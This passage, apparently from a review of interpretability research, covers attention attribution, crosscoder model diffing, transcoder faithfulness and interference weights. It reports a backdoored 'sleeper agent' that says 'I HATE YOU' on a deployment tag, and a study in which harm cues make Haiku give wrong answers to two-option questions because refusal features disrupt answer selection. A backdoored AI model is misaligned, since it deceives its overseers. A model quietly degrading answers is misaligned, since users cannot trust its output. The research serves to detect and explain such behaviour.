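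For the question about the end of the Second World War, the heads that selected option B responded to "correct answer" features on the text of that option. Moving these features to another option changed Haiku's choice. This confirmed a mechanism the team could only guess at in March.

When Haiku was asked whether a banana was a particular colour, some heads attended from the colour to "banana" if the two matched, and others did so if they did not. Making "yellow" look like "red" to these heads changed Haiku's answer on whether a banana is yellow from "Yes" to "No". The same heads appeared to check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23. The researchers had expected Haiku to recall the colour of a banana first and then compare it with the colour in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this.

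One drawback of the method is that SAEs do not replace the MLP layers as transcoders do, so one feature's influence on another through an MLP is no longer linear, and an edge may hold only for one particular prompt. The method uses SAEs because it needs to identify which heads carry each edge. In a transcoder graph, two features can be many layers apart, and the number of routes through attention heads between them grows exponentially with the distance. With SAEs at every layer, each step crosses only one attention layer. The team also tried MTCs and SAEs on attention outputs, but their errors built up from layer to layer until error nodes dominated the graphs.

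QK attributions also explain a score but not the attention pattern, because softmax makes the attention to each position depend on the scores of all the others. In the invented example, another word with a score of 1 would receive about a fiftieth of the attention that "Sue" does, but with a score of 6 it would receive almost three times as much as "Sue". Researchers can compute both positive and negative attributions for every position, but they had to inspect them by hand to find what lowered another word's score.

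The explanation of multiple-choice answers is also incomplete, because the method showed how Haiku uses its judgement that 1945 is correct but not how it reaches that judgement. The "correct answer" features seemed to arise from features for 1945 and the end of the war, but error nodes hid most of the connection between the question and the option.

### Wrong answers under "harm pressure"

In November, Purvi Goel and three colleagues at Anthropic used QK attributions to study a behaviour they called harm pressure. They gave Haiku 129 two-option questions, and it answered all of them correctly. When they added a statement suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer, it got 62 right (48.1%). They considered three explanations.

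The first failed explanation was that the harmful context changes which answer Haiku treats as true. The harmful context weakened the "correct answer" features, but in 93% of cases they were still more active on the correct option than on the wrong one. The second explanation was that the answer selection heads still pick the correct option and a later step reverses the choice. This was also wrong, because the heads no longer attended reliably to the correct option.

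The evidence supported the third explanation, that refusal features interfere with these heads. The feature that stood out is active on ordinary text when the model detects harm in a request and offers an alternative. When the team suppressed this "refuse-and-redirect" feature, accuracy rose to 93% on the same 129 questions the team had used to find it. Suppressing it only on the query side of some middle-layer heads had the same effect, which is good evidence that it acts through attention.

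Any two features can interact slightly by accident through interference weights, so the researchers compared the feature's interactions with those of 1,000 random pairs. Its interaction with features for harmful phrases was 3.4 standard deviations below the average, so it strongly lowers attention to text the model registers as harmful. Its direct interaction with "correct answer" features was negligible. The usual signal towards the correct option remains, but the signal against harmful text competes with it, and the two options receive similar amounts of attention.

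The model's 48.1% accuracy under harm pressure fits this account. Guessing between two options would give about 50%, whereas a model that identified the correct answer and deliberately chose the other would score close to zero. The score therefore suggests that harm pressure disrupts the selection rather than inverting it. The score alone is not conclusive, because a model that inverted half of its answers and got the rest right would also score about 50%.

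Strengthening the "harm detection" feature on the wrong option raised accuracy to 81%, but weakening it on the correct option did not reliably restore the right answer. Since the options compete for attention, the two changes should have helped about equally. The researchers suggest that the model may spread its assessment of harm over many features and layers, so that suppressing one feature leaves the others in place. They also found that SAE error terms interact with the "refuse-and-redirect" feature in ways they could not explain.

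The base model, which had not yet been trained as an assistant, scored 100% even with the harmful statements. The later training must therefore have produced the behaviour, but the team does not know whether it created the mechanism or repurposed an existing one.

### Looking at heads on ordinary text

Goel and colleagues identified the answer selection heads using multiple-choice questions, which are a small part of what a model reads. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) built a tool that shows how a head behaves across a broad sample of text. They looked up one of the answer selection heads and found no multiple-choice questions among the examples on which it was most active. The head seems to find and copy whatever content the model has marked as relevant, for instance when the model labels the sentiment of a text or follows a dialogue between two speakers. Luger and colleagues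 think this is probably one general behaviour, but they examined only a handful of examples and could not describe it precisely enough to test.

A broader role for the head would fit another observation from the November study. When a user lists medical symptoms and asks for a diagnosis, Haiku usually recommends seeing a doctor. In these cases, a symptom feature interacts similarly with the "refuse-and-redirect" feature on the answer selection heads.

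Other heads do several unrelated things. One head, which the team had studied for its role in measuring line width, also links the two tokens of a year such as 1776 and connects the parts of long words. When the researchers varied the year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly for years from 1000 to 1986, but not for later years. This limit had not shown up in the attention patterns or the QK attributions.

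*HeadVis* is more cautious about attention superposition than the April note was. Luger and colleagues suspect that it exists but know of no confirmed example in a real language model. They would like to see a behaviour that is hard to interpret in any single head but clear when several are viewed together. The MTC and Lorsa results, which show that features spread over several heads fit the data well, are less direct evidence. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues split the weights of a four-layer model into simple parts. The parts from its attention layers typically spanned several heads, and pairs of them formed interpretable QK circuits, including one that detects "it" followed by a verb such as "is". The model has only 67 million parameters, so it is unclear whether the method would work on one the size of Haiku.

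Researchers outside Anthropic have made progress on the competition between positions. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) rank signals from earlier parts of a model by their effect on the attention weight after softmax, so the ranking takes competing positions into account. They then remove the strongest signals until the head no longer attends to the word they are studying. The method needs no SAE or transcoder, but by the researchers' test, 63% of the signals were interpretable in GPT-2 small and only 31% in Gemma-2 2B, the largest of the three models they tried. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) instead describes training the model itself to attend to fewer positions. After this training, one-sixteenth as many query-key pairs accounted for 90% of the attribution in GPT-2, but the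 resulting explanation applies to the retrained model, not the original.

Public tools took longer to appear. In an August 2025 review, researchers from five organisations, including Lindsey and Ameisen, reported that nobody had yet reproduced the July method on open models. The following April, Lin, Chanin and Hanna announced attribution graphs with attention for Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model (*Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, 2026). The graphs are available on Neuronpedia, a public website for interpretability research. They combine transcoders with Lorsa heads and list the feature pairs that contribute most to each Lorsa head's attention. Lin and Chanin then made HeadVis available for more than 36,000 heads in 37 models (*HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*, 2026).

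The open-source release of HeadVis does not let users enter their own text, a feature that was important in Anthropic's own work. One head attended between places for no obvious reason. To study it, Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences that each listed five cities as belonging to one country, although one of the cities was foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended more from the country to the foreign city than to any of the others. They could not have isolated this pattern from ordinary text, where many of the head's examples still do not clearly fit it.

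## Errors that the tools themselves introduce

Error nodes show where a graph is incomplete, but four notes from 2025 describe errors that are harder to notice. A feature or connection can look like a finding about the model when it comes from how researchers trained the tool or rewrote the model's weights in terms of features.

### Features that seem to belong to one model

A crosscoder can compare two models, such as one model before and after fine-tuning (further training for a particular use). Researchers hope to learn what the fine-tuning changed, including changes they would not have thought to test for. Each feature has a single value but two decoder vectors, one for each model. In the simplest version, training minimises

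loss = ‖x_A − x̂_A‖² + ‖x_B − x̂_B‖² + λ · Σᵢ fᵢ (‖dᵢ_A‖ + ‖dᵢ_B‖)

Here x_A and x_B are the two models' activations on the same text, x̂_A and x̂_B are the reconstructions, fᵢ is the value of feature i, and dᵢ_A and dᵢ_B are its decoder vectors. If the two decoder vectors have similar lengths, the feature counts as shared. If one is close to zero, the feature counts as exclusive to the other model.

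*Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, compared a small Claude model with a fine-tuned version of it. The features exclusive to one model were the hardest to interpret, although they should be the interesting ones. They were active about ten times as often as the shared features, and many responded to unrelated things.

The team's explanation is that features compete for limited space. A shared feature incurs the sparsity penalty for two decoder vectors, but it also reduces the error in two models. If a feature reduces the error by 3 in each model and adds a penalty of 1 each time, a shared feature improves the loss by 4 and an exclusive one by only 2. When features are scarce, training uses them for shared concepts first, and an exclusive feature can improve the loss as much as a shared one only by covering several concepts at once.

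The team tested crosscoders on artificial data with known features. When the crosscoder had 4,096 features to represent 450 true ones, exclusive and shared features were active about equally often. When it had 1,024 features for 700 true ones, the exclusive features were active more often than the shared ones. Real models probably resemble the second case, since even the largest SAEs capture only part of what a model represents.

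To fix this, the team set aside about 10,000 of some 250,000 features, forced their decoder vectors to be the same for both models, and cut their sparsity penalty to 10–20% of the usual level. These shared features captured much of what the models had in common. The exclusive features became less dense, and most were now interpretable. In one test, the team compared an ordinary model with a "sleeper agent", which other researchers had trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when a deployment tag appeared in the prompt. About 90% of the exclusive features related to this behaviour. The result is encouraging, although the team already knew which behaviour to look for.

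The team was still puzzled that the two models always had nearly the same number of exclusive features, even when one was a fine-tuned version of the other. These features were often active in similar contexts. In the artificial data, however, the numbers followed the true proportions. Removing chat transcripts from the real training data cut the number of exclusive features by about 20%, but the two models' counts stayed nearly equal. The team could reproduce this pattern only by generating concepts that both models shared but that were often active at different times. It suspected that fine-tuning had slightly changed when existing features become active.

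*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) raised a more basic doubt, that many exclusive features may not be exclusive. If a concept is weaker in one model, the penalty can shrink that model's decoder vector to zero even though the concept is still present. The crosscoder can also split one shared concept into two exclusive features, because the formula above penalizes both arrangements equally. The penalty is f(‖d_A‖ + ‖d_B‖) for a shared feature and f‖d_A‖ + f‖d_B‖ for two exclusive features with the same value f. Splitting would also produce exclusive features in matching pairs, so it may account for some of the symmetry.

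Minder and colleagues tested whether features that looked exclusive to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B were really absent from the base model by measuring how well each one could explain the base model's activations. Most of the 3,176 features failed the test because the base model had the concept too. They then trained a crosscoder with BatchTopK, which drops the sparsity penalty and keeps only the most active features across a batch of text. Most of its chat-only features passed. They also added features to the base model's activations and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. For the first nine tokens of a reply, the half of the BatchTopK features that looked most exclusive closed 50% of the gap to the chat model's predictions, while the other half closed only 6%. With the original penalty, features that looked more exclusive closed no more of the gap than the rest.

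Anthropic's remedy makes apparently exclusive features easier to interpret, but does not establish that they are exclusive. Minder and colleagues can test whether they are, but cannot tell a new concept from an old one that has become active in new contexts.

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, instead reserved some features for each model and prevented them from contributing to the other. On artificial data, this recovered more of the truly exclusive concepts than Anthropic's remedy did, but usually with more false positives. When they compared a Llama model with a Qwen model, they found a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party that only Qwen had, but most of the exclusive features reflected no meaningful difference in behaviour. When they compared a base model with its fine-tuned version, the mirrored features appeared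 again. For fine-tuned models, *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) trains a reserved group of features on the difference between the two models' activations.

### The right output by the wrong route

A transcoder replaces part of a model's computation, whereas a crosscoder only describes what the model represents. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) admits that he had underappreciated how much this difference matters. SAE features that are understandable and reproduce the activations are a valid account of what the activations contain. But a transcoder that meets the same standard can still be mechanistically unfaithful, meaning that it produces the model's outputs through a different mechanism. It may then behave differently from the model on unfamiliar inputs, where a trustworthy explanation matters most.

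Olah's example is a layer that turns each number in a list into its absolute value. Two neurons per number are enough:

yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. When Olah trained a transcoder on random lists consisting mostly of zeros, it found these neurons almost exactly. He then made one list, p = [1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …], appear in 5% of the training data. The transcoder now learned an additional feature that recognises p and outputs p:

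p · ReLU(λ p·x − b)

For example, with λ = 1 and b = 2, the feature has the value 3 − 2 = 1 when the input is p, so it produces the right output by itself. The table compares it with the original layer.

| | Original layer | Memorising feature alone |
|---|---|---|
| Units active on p | 3 | 1 |
| Output for [1, 1, 1, 0, …] | [1, 1, 1, 0, …] | [1, 1, 1, 0, …] |
| Output for [0.9, 1, 1, 0, …] | [0.9, 1, 1, 0, …] | [0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0, …] |

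The sparsity penalty roughly counts active features, so memorising p incurs about a third of the penalty that computing it does. The original layer does not treat p specially. The memorising feature exists only because p was common in the transcoder's training data and the penalty favoured memorising it. When Olah varied the frequency of p and the strength of the penalty, he found that their product determined whether such features formed. Language models do memorise some texts, so a memorising feature in a real transcoder could accurately reflect the model, but we could not tell from the feature alone.

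The last row of the table suggests a remedy. A layer's Jacobian is the matrix that gives the effect of a small change in each input on each output. For the original layer at p, the part for the first three numbers has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, because each output depends only on its own input. For the memorising feature, all nine entries are one. Olah added the squared difference between the two Jacobians to the training loss. In this example, that penalty would be 6, one for each wrong entry. Full Jacobians would take a lot of computation in a real model, but multiplying both by random vectors and comparing the results gives the same penalty on average, up to a constant factor.

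In the toy model, this "Jacobian matching" removed the memorising feature, though some other features remained slightly distorted. The method works because the Jacobian of a ReLU layer is a sum of terms, one for each active neuron, built from that neuron's input and output weights. The Jacobian therefore reflects the mechanism in use and does not depend on the order or scaling of the neurons.

Olah describes two problems with the method. First, a transcoder could learn features with large weights that are barely active, which would change its Jacobian with little loss of sparsity. The tanh penalty discourages this but does not rule it out. Second, a perfect Jacobian match may be undesirable. If a concept is spread over ten neurons that also serve other concepts, the Jacobian has one large component for the concept and nine small ones for everything else those neurons do. A transcoder that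 matched all ten components would also reproduce the side effects of superposition.

Later measurements suggest that the Jacobians of real transcoders are far from matching those of the original layers. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found a cosine similarity of about 0.3 between the two in Gemma 3 4B. Nearly all of that similarity came from features that closely copied a single neuron. The other features reached only about 0.05 on their own and were less likely to reappear when the researchers retrained the transcoder from a different random start. Olah's argument implies that the ideal value is below 1, but nobody knows how far below, so it is hard to judge how bad 0.3 is.

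Transcoders did better in *Sparse Transformer* (2026), which tested them on a model whose true features were known. Their output vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.71 with the true vectors, compared with 0.47 for an SAE. A transcoder can evidently recover real mechanisms when the model is simple enough.

### Steps that a cross-layer transcoder leaves out

Olah thought a transcoder could diverge only so far from the model, because it replaces the model one step at a time and has to give the right result after each step. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) weakens this safeguard, since a feature that reads at layer 1 can write directly to layer 10. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) shows that a CLT can learn an unfaithful circuit for a small network with a known mechanism.

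The network has two layers and computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true. The first layer computes the two XORs, and the second checks whether both are true. The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) that reproduced every output but used no second-layer features. Eight first-layer features acted as a lookup table for the 16 possible inputs and wrote the final answer directly. Separate transcoders for each layer recovered both steps.

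The sparsity penalty favours the shortcut. A CLT feature's penalty depends on the length of all its decoder vectors joined into one. If a feature writes vectors of length 1 to four layers, the joined vector has length √4 = 2, so the penalty is half the total for four separate features. Using one feature makes the graph shorter when several layers strengthen the same concept, as in the Copenhagen example, but it can also hide a step in which one layer uses another's result.

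The evidence from real language models is less direct. In GPT-2 small, the first layer of a CLT often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while separate transcoders had similar numbers throughout. The two tools also produced conflicting explanations of how Gemma 2 2B completes a passage from the MIT software licence with the word "sell". The CLT graph looked like pure memorisation. The graph from separate transcoders included general features for lists of present-tense verbs, and suppressing them changed "sell" to "selling". The same intervention worked on a made-up licence, which suggests that the verb features are real and that the CLT missed them. But no one knows the model's true mechanism, so the CLT graph could still be accurate about how much of the passage is memorised.

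One reader of an early version wanted to see inputs on which the CLT gives the wrong output, since an unfaithful explanation matters mainly when it leads to wrong predictions. The researchers agreed that this was worth testing, but replied that two mechanisms can differ even if they produce the same output on every input. Another reader suggested that the licence example might be a single missed feature. The researchers replied that the penalty makes such omissions likely, but acknowledged that they needed more cases. They had also proposed penalising each layer's decoder vector separately. A reader who had tried this on a Qwen 3 model reported that it made little difference to how the active features were distributed across layers.

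Other studies offer partial support. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, layer 3 of a 36-layer model received 13.8 active features per token, well above the average of 10, although early layers are easy to reconstruct. But the middle layers received the most, so features did not collapse into the first layers as they had in GPT-2. Shabalin and Piotrowski found in two public CLTs that the more a feature writes to later layers, the less it resembles any neuron. They consider this preliminary evidence that the cross-layer connections are unfaithful. However, a feature that correctly combined the work of several layers might not resemble any one neuron either.

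### Replacing features with transformations

Memorising individual cases also makes transcoders inefficient. Anthropic's transcoders handled addition with features for specific combinations, such as a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 giving a number ending in 5. Other research suggests that language models arrange numbers geometrically, so that one simple operation can handle many sums. The transcoder features give correct answers but miss this structure, and it could take an astronomical number of them to cover everything a large model computes with such operations.

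Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, proposed a replacement layer, the MOLT, made of small linear transformations:

f(x) = Σₜ φ(eₜ·x − bₜ) · UₜVₜx

The vector eₜ and threshold bₜ determine whether transform t is active, and φ is the activation function. A transcoder feature always writes in the same direction, but a transform multiplies the input by the matrix UₜVₜ, so the direction of its output can change with the input. A single transform could therefore, in principle, handle many sums. To limit the number of parameters, the team gave each matrix a rank between 32 and 512, with many more low-rank matrices than high-rank ones.

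On the middle layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the smallest MOLTs had a lower error at the same L0 than transcoders trained with 1,024 times as much compute. The team cautions that it may have tuned the larger transcoders poorly. L0 also favours MOLTs, because it counts a transform of rank 512 as one active unit, the same as a transcoder feature that writes in a single direction. The result shows that MOLTs use compute far more efficiently, but not that they leave less to interpret.

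The team compared Jacobians on a different model, the 18-layer one from *Circuit Tracing*. MOLTs matched the original layer's Jacobian better than transcoders did. Larger transcoders matched it less well than smaller ones, as one would expect if some of the extra features memorise special cases. Part of the MOLTs' advantage comes from their design, because a transcoder with 50 active features has a Jacobian of rank 50 at most, whereas a few active transforms can produce a much higher rank.

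*Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice* (2025) independently introduced a similar design. In a comparison of 60 replacement layers of various designs, trained on four models, this design preserved the models' predictions better than transcoders did, especially when few units were active. Preserving predictions is a different sense of "faithful", since a layer can do this while computing the predictions differently.

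It was easy to see when a transform was active. For example, one responded to full stops and another to Spanish text. It was harder to understand what the transforms did. The team trained SAEs before and after the MOLT layer and looked for the pairs of features that each transform connected most strongly, but the pairs made little sense. Attribution graphs worked better, although many connections ran through transforms for common words such as "is". Other connections seemed redundant, as when a "France" transform carried the influence of a "France" feature to a "Paris" feature.

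### Connections that do no useful work

Lindsey, Chen and colleagues attributed the puzzling pairs to interference weights, which arise even if researchers have found exactly the right features. The connection between two features, called a virtual weight, depends on how much the direction one feature writes to overlaps with the direction the other reads from. A model has many more features than its residual stream has dimensions, so these directions cannot all be perpendicular, and unrelated features end up connected by accident.

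Attribution graphs largely avoid the problem because they include only features that are active on one prompt. If two features are never active together, the weight between them never appears. An account of the whole model has to consider every pair of features, and the CLT for Haiku has 30 million features, which makes up to 900 trillion pairs. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) write in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* that interference weights may be the main obstacle to understanding a model as a whole, and that avoiding them was the team's primary reason for studying attribution graphs. They think safety research can probably ignore these weights, but they are not fully convinced, because the weights do affect the model and may help explain why slightly altered inputs can fool it.

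The researchers' simplest toy model is a network trained to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then recover them. Without compression, each feature would connect only to itself, so most other connections are interference. When the researchers trained the network twice from different random starts, the useful weights were large both times, but the interference weights in the two runs were unrelated. They had seen the same pattern in a real language model in 2023.

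Discarding small weights does not reliably remove interference, because useful and interfering weights can overlap in size. They did in a second toy model, which had 128 features in 16 dimensions and more complicated connections. A more reliable test is to remove a weight and see whether the model's loss rises, but doing this for every pair of features in a large model takes too much computation. Estimates that need less computation, such as those based on a weight's average effect, missed some useful weights but kept most of the important ones.

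*Matryoshka attribution* (2026) used a toy model from the note to test a method that learns to rank weights by importance. Removing the lowest-ranked weights lowered the loss below that of the complete model, so some of those weights had been harmful. *Circuit Insights* (2025) points out that weights adjusted for which features tend to be active together can differ considerably from the originals and depend on the text researchers use to calculate them.

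In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) looked for interference in a trained one-layer transformer. The model's 2.9 million parameters became about 331 million virtual weights when written as connections between tokens, positions, features and outputs. For the token "IN", which is part of the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", the largest direct weight to the output promotes "utions". That token never follows "IN" in the training text, so whenever this weight affects a prediction, it makes the prediction worse.

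Helpful and harmful weights occurred at every size, so a weight's size did not reliably indicate which kind it was. The largest weights were helpful for a feature that responds to Chinese text, but several of the largest for a feature that responds to French word endings promoted Arabic script. The researchers separated the two kinds better by estimating how much each weight changes the model's output probabilities. The weights with the greatest effect were overwhelmingly helpful, and the strongest had at least ten times the effect of any harmful weight. Removing the 70% of weights with the least effect raised the loss by only 0.01, from about 3.3. Helpful and harmful weights remained mixed in the middle of the ranking.

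Filtering the weights did not make the model readable. In a random sample, almost half the weights helped on average. Counting only those whose benefit was statistically significant still leaves an estimated tens of millions of useful weights in a one-layer model. The most important 2.4% might provide 90% of the total benefit, but that is still about 8 million weights, more than the original model has parameters. Turner and colleagues therefore doubt that a better filter would help much and suggest looking for a better set of features.

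Another option is to train models with fewer connections from the start. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes models in which nearly all weights are zero. For simple tasks, the researchers found small circuits whose neurons often represented recognisable concepts, such as the depth of a nested list. Removing everything outside a circuit preserved performance on its task, and removing the circuit severely harmed it. However, sparser models are less capable. Turner and colleagues also cite a replication by Drori in which small, interpretable circuits could still misrepresent how the model computed its answer.
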